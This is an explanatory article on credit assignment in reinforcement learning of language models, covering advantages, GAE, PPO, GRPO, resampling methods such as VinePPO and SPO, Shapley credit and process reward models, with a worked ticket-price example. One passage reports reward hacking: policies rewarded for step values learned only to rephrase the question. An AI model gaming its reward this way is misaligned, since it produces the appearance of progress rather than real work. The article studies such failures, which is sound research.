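# Token-level and process reward models for credit assignment in reinforcement learning of language models

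## Why one reward per answer does not show which step failed

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a number (the reward) records how well things turned out, and training makes high-reward actions more probable. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to write from large bodies of text, above all for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with the known one, and the whole answer, however long, gets a single reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of the answer were responsible for that reward. Process reward models and token-level reward models are attempts to solve it by scoring individual parts of the answer.

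Take a small arithmetic problem. Three friends buy two 12-dollar tickets each and have a 10-dollar coupon. What do they pay in all? The right total is 62 dollars. A model answers in four steps:

1. There are 3 × 2 = 6 tickets.
2. The tickets cost 6 × 12 = 72.
3. With the coupon, the total is 72 + 10 = 82.
4. The answer is 82.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. The first error is in step 3, which adds the coupon instead of subtracting it. Step 4 only repeats the result of step 3. A teacher would mark step 3 as wrong, but a program that compares the final answer, 82, with the correct answer, 62, returns only a reward of 0, which doesn't show which step was wrong.

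### Rewards, values and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the rule that produces these probabilities is the policy. A response is one complete output sampled from the policy for a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A step is a block of consecutive tokens that forms one move in the reasoning, such as one of the four lines above.

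An outcome reward is one number for the whole response, and it is called a verifiable reward if a rule or program computes it. A process reward is a number for one step, and a model that outputs process rewards is a process reward model (PRM). A token-level reward is a number for one token. For the failed response, the outcome reward is 0, the process rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a token-level reward could apply to the plus sign in step 3 but not to the rest of that line.

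None of these is yet what the training update needs. The update works with advantages, and an advantage depends on a value. The value $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from a given point in the response; when the only reward is 1 for a right answer, it is simply the chance of ending up right from there. The advantage of an action is the difference between the expected reward once the model has taken it, $Q(s,a)$, and the value beforehand:

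$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the policy solves the ticket problem in half of its attempts, that reaching 72 leaves those odds where they were, and that no attempt recovers once it has written 82. The failed response then looks like this:

| Step | Process reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
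| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns should differ, because a correct step doesn't always raise the chance of success and a wrong step doesn't always lower it. Steps 1 and 2 are correct but leave the chance unchanged, so their advantage is zero. Only step 3 lowers it. Step 4 is wrong, but its advantage is also zero because it doesn't lower the chance any further.

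### From the advantage to the update

Most methods in this field share one formula. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the policy-gradient estimator as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_t(\theta), \qquad \ell_t(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of sampled tokens, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\ell_t$ for the log-probability of token $a_t$, and the hat on $\hat A_t$ marks an estimate. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more probable. The advantage multiplies it: a positive one pushes the token's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size sets how hard. What remains open is which number to put in for $\hat A_t$, and nearly all the methods for finer credit are answers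 to that.

The crudest way to weight a policy-gradient update is by the reward $R$ of the whole response minus some baseline $b$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the same factor $R - b$ multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

Giving every token in a response the same reward still works on average. Over thousands of samples, "72 + 10" appears only in failed responses, while "6 × 12 = 72" appears in both good and bad ones, so the updates to the correct line largely cancel. But the estimate from any one response is noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance of such an estimate grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects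 of the actions before and after it. Episodes in language-model training have become very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a response at about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and at roughly 23,000 on average for DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with a single reward for all of those tokens.

### The learned value model and PPO

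The classical remedy is to learn the value. If a second network predicts $V$ at every point, the training can compare neighbouring predictions and see where the prospects dropped. Schulman and colleagues start from the one-step difference

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

in which $r_t$ is the reward at that moment and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Their generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these differences from $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

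$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later steps affect the estimate for each step. With the values from the table, $\gamma = 1$ and each step treated as one action, $\lambda = 0$ gives the four steps 0, 0, −0.5 and 0, which is exactly right. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to the final reward minus the value before the step. This gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which penalizes the two correct steps as much as the error, even though the value model is perfect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the steps get −0.125, −0.25, −0.5 and 0.

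Setting $\lambda = 0$ is not always best, because a real value model makes errors and at $\lambda = 0$ those errors bias the gradient. At $\lambda = 1$ the gradient is right on average whatever the value model predicts, but its variance is high. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, since a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Every process reward model involves the same tradeoff, because accurate step scores reduce noise but inaccurate ones misdirect training.

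Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) combines this estimate with a brake on the update. Sampling text is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on the same batch, but Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain estimator often wrecks the policy. They therefore follow the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it, and maximise

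$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Clipping limits how far a token's probability moves in one round, whether or not the change is warranted. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token starts at probability 0.10 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability past 0.12 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit on the update averaged −0.39. The value model is trained at the same time, by minimising the squared error of its predictions.

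### GRPO and the ticket problem

For language models the value network turned out to be the awkward part. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, give two reasons. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to memory and computation. And since the reward normally arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a network that predicts accurately at every token before that. Their alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token $t$ of response $i$ gets the same advantage:

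$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}, \qquad C_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\right)$$

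Here $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that response. The KL penalty $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose we sample four responses to the ticket problem, and two end in 62 and two in 82. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every token in the right responses gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every token in the wrong ones gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. In a failed response, "6 × 12 = 72" gets the same −1 as "72 + 10 = 82". We can read this as the $\lambda = 1$ case of GAE with the value fixed at its starting level of 0.5 and the result rescaled. The fixed value does not reflect the sharp drop in the chance of success at step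 3, so even the harmless step 4 gets the full penalty.

A model can still learn from one reward per answer. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school set GSM8K. Methods that assign finer credit need to improve on this baseline by enough to justify the extra resources they use.

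### Opposite updates on the same text

A uniform penalty on an incorrect response also discourages the correct steps in it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect responses collected during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the steps before the first error made up 34% of the response.

Successful and failed responses often begin with the same correct steps. The update then raises the probability of those steps for the successful responses and lowers it for the failed ones, which Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. If all four ticket responses begin with steps 1 and 2 in identical words, the two contributions of +1 and the two of −1 sum to zero.

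For steps 1 and 2, this cancellation is correct, since the table above shows that their net should be zero. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO treats an identical shared opening as if it had received the average reward of the responses that contain it. GRPO therefore contains a rough step-level estimate. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common variant of the objective that weights every token in the group equally. Under the original formula, which divides by each response's own length, the cancellation is only approximate.

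A correct step can become less likely when more failed responses than successful ones contain it. Suppose both failed responses but only one successful response open with steps 1 and 2 word for word, while the other successful response starts by working out that each friend owes 24. The shared opening then receives +1, −1 and −1, so its probability falls because of chance in which four responses were sampled, even though the opening is correct. Larger groups reduce this effect but do not eliminate it.

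This hidden averaging happens only where responses share identical tokens from the start. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six responses, 99.8% of the groups contained some overlap, and the overlapping portion grew during training. The 99.8% is weak evidence that the averaging helps, however, because two responses that share only their first token already count. GRPO also treats "There are 3 × 2 = 6 tickets" and "Six tickets in total" as unrelated strings, even though a reader would recognize the same step. From the first differing word onwards, GRPO credits each response using only its own +1 or −1.

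### No signal when every response fails

If all four responses end in 82, all four rewards are 0. The numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator of the GRPO formula are then both zero, so the expression is undefined, and implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The same happens when all four responses are correct, but little is lost in that case. The model could have learned from the failed group, because a response that reached 72 and then mishandled the coupon is closer to the goal than one that miscounted the tickets. An outcome reward gives both responses 0, so it cannot distinguish them.

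If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) applies this formula to a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K. Prompted without examples, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so a group of eight was entirely wrong with probability 0.994. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of the groups then had the mix of right and wrong answers that provides a training signal. Switching to a related algorithm does not help when every response is wrong, because according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with no correct response gives no gradient under GRPO, its older relative REINFORCE, or RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others.

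When every answer in a group gets the same reward, only the KL penalty is left to update the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems that one small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update, so training restrained the policy without improving it.

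*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to handle empty groups. DAPO samples replacements for them, GRESO skips prompts it predicts will produce them, and RL-ZVP builds an artificial advantage from the policy's uncertainty at each token. Skipping saves computation and replacing requires extra sampling, but neither lets the policy learn from the failed attempts.

Missing signal does not explain all slow learning, though. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Every prompt had a usable update in at least one run, and 35 improved slowly despite having at least as many usable updates as the average prompt that the model did learn from. The counts alone cannot show whether those updates carried poor information or the model lacked something that redistributing credit would not supply.

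### Where process supervision came from

Schulman and colleagues trace the name "credit assignment problem" to Marvin Minsky in 1961, long before language models. For language models, *DTCA* (2026) credits process supervision to Uesato and colleagues in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual reasoning steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents this dataset as typical of the earliest approach. Human labels are slow and costly to collect, and much of the later work the survey describes replaces them with automatic ones.

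The literature has grown quickly since. Zhang's survey covers January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and includes 69 of the 92 papers he screened. He classes 56 as credit-assignment methods and 13 as related work. Among the methods, 21 deal with reasoning in a single response, 31 wholly or partly with agents that act over many turns, and 4 with several agents at once. Zhang does not claim that his review is systematic and warns that his search may have missed new preprints, so the true number is probably higher.

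## Defining a step's credit and measuring it by resampling

A score on a reasoning step can mean that the step is correct, that the policy will probably succeed from there, or that the step changed the chance of success. The ticket problem with slightly more realistic success rates shows how these differ. The policy still solves the problem in half of its attempts, but each correct step now raises the chance of success somewhat, and the policy occasionally notices its mistake after writing 82 and recovers.

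| Point in the response | Correct? | Chance of success from here | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | – | 0.5 | – |
| 1. 6 tickets | yes | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | yes | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | no | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | no | 0 | −0.1 |

The third column is the value and the last is the advantage. Unlike a step's correctness, which is the same whoever wrote it, the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. A stronger model would recover from 82 more often.

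A correct step can lower the chance of success. Suppose the model had correctly written that the coupon takes 10/3 dollars off each friend's share. If it then rounds this to 3.33, it gets 3 × 20.67 = 62.01 and fails. A step with a faulty justification can also raise the chance of success by reaching 62, so it receives a higher value and a positive advantage.

Value and advantage also rank steps differently. Step 2 has a value of 0.7, but the chance of success was already 0.6 before the model wrote it. If the model had only restated the question, the chance would have stayed at 0.6, so that step would have had a value of 0.6 and an advantage of 0. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each one and discards the lowest-scoring ones. When steps were scored by value, the search kept a step that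 had cut the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising position, and dropped a step that had raised the chance by 0.20 from a worse position.

### Telling a real change from sampling error

Nobody can read the chance of success off the text, but one can estimate it by resampling. Cut the response after a step, let the policy finish it $n$ times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. If the true chance is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

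$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the squared errors of two independent estimates add up when we subtract one from the other.

With 10 continuations per point, the typical counts of right answers in the ticket problem are 5, 6, 7, 1 and 0. The change at step 3 is −0.6 with a standard error of 0.17, so it is about three and a half standard errors from zero and easy to detect. Step 2 raises the value by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero. In about 24% of repetitions, the count after step 2 would be lower than the count after step 1, and a correct, helpful step would get a negative score. We would need 180 continuations at each of the two points to reduce the standard error to 0.05, half the difference.

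The estimate after step 1 counts positively toward step 1's score and negatively toward step 2's. If eight continuations from that point happen to succeed instead of six, step 1 looks better than it is and step 2 looks worse by the same amount.

This noise matters less for training the policy than for interpreting individual scores, because the errors are as likely to be positive as negative and tend to cancel over the thousands of steps in a batch. The errors matter more when someone stores the counts as labels for training a process reward model.

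### What a reward for changes in value adds

It seems natural to pay the policy for each rise in its chance of success, on top of the outcome reward. Older theory shows that this may add less than it appears to. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, starts from any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

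$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, as before. Such a bonus never changes which policy is optimal. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, it is also the only safe kind, in the sense that any other addition can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

The reason is that the intermediate potentials cancel. If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is zero once the response has ended, the bonuses from a given step to the end add up to minus the potential just before that step, whatever the policy writes. In the ticket problem, with the policy's own value as the potential, the bonuses are the four changes in the table. From step 2 onwards they sum to 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.6, which is minus the value of 0.6 before step 2.

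A policy gradient that weights step 2 by all the reward that follows therefore uses 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 in this failed response and 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 in a successful one. This is the outcome minus a baseline. A baseline that depends only on the earlier text does not alter the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible next moves must sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = 0$$

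Wiewiora reached a similar result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but has the potential added to its initial estimates of future reward.

A good baseline is still useful because it reduces noise. But it doesn't change the training objective, and it adds no information beyond what many more samples of the outcome would provide.

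Rewarding a step's value is riskier than rewarding the change in value. After step 2, each further line that restates the problem would earn another 0.7. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences in potential. Setlur and colleagues saw such a failure in language models when they rewarded steps by their value under a strong model, and training produced policies that only rephrased the question.

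### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues therefore reward progress, their word for the change in the chance of success, but they measure it with a second policy. They call this policy the prover, $\mu$, and the one in training the base policy, $\pi$. Each step $a$ in state $s$ gets the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the base policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term.

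If the prover and base policy are the same, the weight equals $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The second term is a baseline, so the average gradient has the same direction as in outcome-only training but is larger. A different prover would not change this if its progress were summed over all remaining steps, because progress is a difference in potential and the sum would reduce to a baseline and a rescaled outcome. The weight above avoids this cancellation because it includes only the current step's progress. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues therefore does not cover it, so the choice of prover matters.

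A useful prover has to separate the steps that the base policy tends to write, and its judgement must not run against the base policy's own prospects. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised update, a lower bound on the improvement that rises with the first property and falls as the two policies' advantages conflict. A convenient family of provers is Best-of-$K$: let the base policy finish the solution $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the base policy succeeds with chance $p$, this prover succeeds with chance $1-(1-p)^K$. For the ticket problem, the formula gives the following progress scores:

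| Step | Base policy itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.03 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

With 32 attempts, the prover nearly always recovers from 82, so the error barely lowers its chance of success, and the line that commits to the wrong answer gets the blame instead. Best-of-4 is more helpful on hard problems. If a step raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10, the gain is 0.05 under the base policy and 0.16 under Best-of-4.

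In an artificial test, Setlur and colleagues hid a short sequence of tokens and rewarded a policy only for writing all of it. Outcome-only training made no progress. With a prover of medium strength, the policy reached 100% in 350 iterations, while much weaker or stronger provers gave advantages close to zero in most states.

They then trained models to predict progress, called process advantage verifiers, and tested them with Google's Gemma models on MATH. Beam search with the effective reward was more than 8% more accurate than the usual alternative, which samples complete answers and picks the one that a trained outcome model scores highest. For the 2-billion-parameter model, Best-of-4 was a better prover than Best-of-2 or Best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from serving as its own prover.

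In reinforcement learning, the verifiers raised test accuracy over outcome-only training by more than 7% (the paper's abstract says more than 6%) for base policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and training reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though each base policy overtook it within a few updates, so the gains are hard to explain as imitation of a better teacher. Setlur and colleagues attribute them to exploration, because a good step in a failed response is still reinforced. Their sampling results fit this explanation. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained policy solved fewer problems than the model had before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained on progress stayed ahead of the outcome-trained one throughout. Earlier automatic process rewards had gained only 1 to 2% over outcome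 rewards, so this was an important result in 2024, but it covers one model family and one type of task.

### Resampling during training

One can also use continuations to estimate the policy's own advantage more accurately, without a separate verifier or prover. By the argument above, this does not change the average gradient and is meant only to reduce its noise.

VinePPO, a method from 2024, keeps PPO's clipped update but estimates values by resampling instead of with a value network. Each round of training goes like this:

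1. The policy writes a response, and simple rules such as line breaks divide it into steps.
2. At each boundary the current policy writes $K$ new continuations, and the share of right answers is the value there.
3. The value after a step minus the value before it is the advantage of that step.
4. PPO updates the policy with these advantages, and the continuations play no further part.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segment Policy Optimization* for replacing the value network because each prompt is in effect its own environment, and a network that sees perhaps eight responses per prompt has little chance to learn how they tend to end. Sampling continuations avoids this learning problem but requires generating many more responses. A MATH solution has about eight steps on average, so at nine continuations per boundary, the number Guo and colleagues use in their own method, one response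 requires about 72 extra ones. VinePPO still beat PPO on MATH and GSM8K, in up to three times less wall-clock time. Solutions in those datasets are short, though, and Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments on long reasoning because they considered it impractical there.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) needs fewer continuations because it measures the value at fewer points. If the policy gave every token in a stretch of text a probability near 1, its chance of success can hardly have changed over that stretch. SPO-chain, the version for short responses, therefore counts the tokens that had a probability below 0.9 when the policy wrote them, called cutpoints, and ends a segment after every fifth one. In one example from the paper, a model had to calculate the price of 24 maple trees and wrote 600 × 300 instead of 24 × 300. The digit 6, where the mistake began, was a cutpoint.

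The policy generates nine continuations at each segment boundary, and the advantage is again the difference between neighbouring values. SPO-chain applies this advantage only to the cutpoints and ignores the near-certain tokens, a rule Guo and colleagues call a probability mask. In their grade-school maths experiments, SPO-chain averaged fewer than 27 extra continuations per response, since it used fewer in total than a version with three equal-length segments per response.

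Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and report an advantage of 6 to 12 percentage points over PPO and GRPO. SPO-chain was also more accurate than VinePPO there and spent less time generating text. Their ablation shows how much of the gain over GRPO comes from better advantages and how much from the mask:

| GSM8K accuracy | All tokens | Cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
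| GRPO, one advantage per response | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain, one advantage per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Resampling adds 9.3 points when the update uses every token, but only 3.1 points when both methods use the mask. The mask needs no continuations, so a developer with limited compute would try it first. Placing a segment boundary after every second cutpoint worked slightly better than after every fifth, but placing one after every hundredth worked much worse. On MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer segments.

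Even this takes too much compute for long responses, so SPO-tree reuses the continuations as training data. The policy writes six openings of a fixed length from the prompt, then six extensions of each opening, then six completions of each extension, for a total of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 responses per question. A complete response has a value of 1 or 0, and each earlier segment has the average value of the six segments that continue it. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments written from the same point.

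Sharing openings between responses greatly reduces the number of tokens needed. With segments of 600 tokens, the first two layers contain 42 segments, or 25,200 tokens, whereas the first 1,200 tokens of 216 separate responses would total 259,200. Guo and colleagues spread the responses to each question over eight training iterations to keep a few questions from dominating the updates.

They compared SPO-tree with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, training first with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. The scores are for MATH500, a 500-problem test set:

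| Token limit at test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the limit rises. So SPO-tree mostly taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, as Guo and colleagues also interpret it. There is little sign that the model could solve many more problems. Only SPO-tree used the probability mask in these runs, so given the GSM8K ablation, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the tree.

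### Credit that does not depend on the order of the steps

VinePPO and SPO score a step at the position where it occurred, which can undervalue a step that overlaps with an earlier one. Suppose the policy would succeed with probability 0.7 given "6 × 12 = 72" without the line that counts the tickets. Then the counting line adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because "6 × 12 = 72" makes it redundant.

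The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a contribution over all possible orders. The count adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.05. The multiplication adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.2, the rise from 0.5 to 0.7. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a learned reward model's score among units of text. It gives each unit its share as a reward at the unit's last token and can mix these rewards with the original reward at the end.

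*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning steps. It rearranges the steps of a response into alternative chains, measures what each step adds in each chain, and uses the resulting Sequential Shapley Values as the advantage baseline in PPO. Steps with zero credit are candidates for removal, which shortens the reasoning. On seven benchmarks, Li and colleagues report better results than GRPO, VinePPO and SPO, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and token reductions of up to 18.1%, though typical gains are presumably smaller.

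Zhang points out in his survey that exact Shapley values for $n$ segments require the success rate of $2^n$ combinations. Eight steps have 256 combinations, so at nine continuations each, a single response needs 2,304 continuations, against 72 for VinePPO. Any practical version has to approximate, and SCAR does so by sampling. Rearranged chains may also be texts that the policy would never write, in which case its success rate on them is weak evidence about the response it did write.

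### What a resampled difference identifies

It is tempting to call any of these numbers the causal effect of a step, but an effect is always relative to something else the model could have written. Zhang makes the comparison explicit. For a step $a$ in state $z$, he defines credit as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid z\right], \qquad a' \sim q$$

Here $R(a)$ is the final reward after the step the model took, and $R(a')$ is the final reward after an alternative step drawn from a reference distribution $q$. Both branches must use the same continuation policy, length limit, answer checker and treatment of randomness. If the policy generates both the alternatives and the continuations, $\Delta$ is the ordinary advantage.

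A step's credit depends on the reference it is compared with, and changing the reference can change even the sign. In the ticket problem, "72 + 10 = 82" scores 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 against the policy's average next step. It scores 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 against the correct step, "72 − 10 = 62", assuming the policy always succeeds from there. Against "72 × 10 = 720", from which the policy never recovers, it scores 0.1 − 0 = +0.1.

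Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which resampling measures $\Delta$ correctly. The average difference in reward between the two actions is an unbiased estimate if both start from the same restored state and both branches are treated alike afterward. Estimating $\Delta$ from recorded responses, without resampling, requires more assumptions. Among responses in the same state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well either action would have turned out, and both actions must have a nonzero chance of occurring.

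His second proposition shows what can go wrong if part of the state is hidden. Let a fair coin decide which of two actions the model takes, and suppose that the recorded text never mentions the coin and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds would produce exactly these records:

| Coin | Action taken | Reward observed | Reward of the other action, world A | Reward of the other action, world B |
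|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 would always earn 1 and action 0 would earn 1 half of the time, so the effect of choosing action 1 over action 0 is +1/2. In world B, this effect is −1/2. We cannot tell which world is real by collecting more data of this kind, because the two differ only in rewards that nobody observed.

The danger is small for a mathematical solution, since the text so far is almost the whole state. It is much greater for agents that act on websites or files that nobody can reset. Even with plain text, feeding a partial response back into the model differs slightly from resuming the original run with its stored intermediate computations and random sampler state. Zhang cites a 2026 result by Matteson that this difference adds noise to estimates of token credit. He recommends repeating nominally identical branches and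 measuring how much their results vary, because a difference between two steps means little if it is no larger than this variation. Value networks, process reward models and judge models score a step without running continuations, so Zhang treats their scores as proxies until someone has checked them against continuations or a direct intervention.

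## Labelling steps and training a step-level reward model

Scoring steps by resampling takes a lot of compute because the resampling must be repeated for every response. A process reward model (PRM) moves most of the work into one preparatory stage. Developers label the steps of a stored collection of responses and train a model to predict the labels. The model can then score every step of a new response in one pass. Most PRMs are discriminative, which means they output only a number for each step, whereas a generative PRM writes out its reasons first.

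Building a discriminative PRM goes like this:

1. Split each response into steps, usually at line breaks or blank lines.
2. Give step $t$ the label $y_t = 1$ if it is good and $y_t = 0$ if it is bad.
3. Take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small scoring head. At the last token of step $t$, the head outputs a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1.
4. Train the model to bring its scores close to the labels.
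5. Test it on responses that were not in the training data.

The training minimises the cross-entropy over the $T$ labelled steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

Suppose a half-trained PRM scores the first three steps of the failed ticket response 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The three loss terms are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.36, so training mostly lowers the score of "72 + 10 = 82". If someone had mistakenly labelled that step as good, its term would be 1.20, and training would raise its score instead.

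This sum leaves out step 4 because "The answer is 82" follows correctly from a false line, so it has no clear label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore delete every step after the first one labelled 0.

### Human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built the PRM800K dataset from a GPT-4 version's solutions to MATH problems. Human labellers saw the correct final answer but no model solution. They marked each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step, so labelling the steps took about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution was right.

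The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because human time was scarce, Lightman and colleagues sent labellers the wrong solutions that the PRM had rated most highly, retraining it on the labels so far over ten rounds. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

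To join the main phase of the project, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. This threshold suggests how much disagreement the project had to tolerate even among screened labellers, though it does not measure the dataset's error rate.

Lightman and colleagues evaluated the PRM by best-of-$N$ selection. A model writes $N$ solutions to each problem, the PRM scores them, and the metric is how often the top-scoring solution has the right answer. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so the ticket response above would get 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.26. Using the lowest step score instead changed the results by less than a percentage point. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the top-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems.

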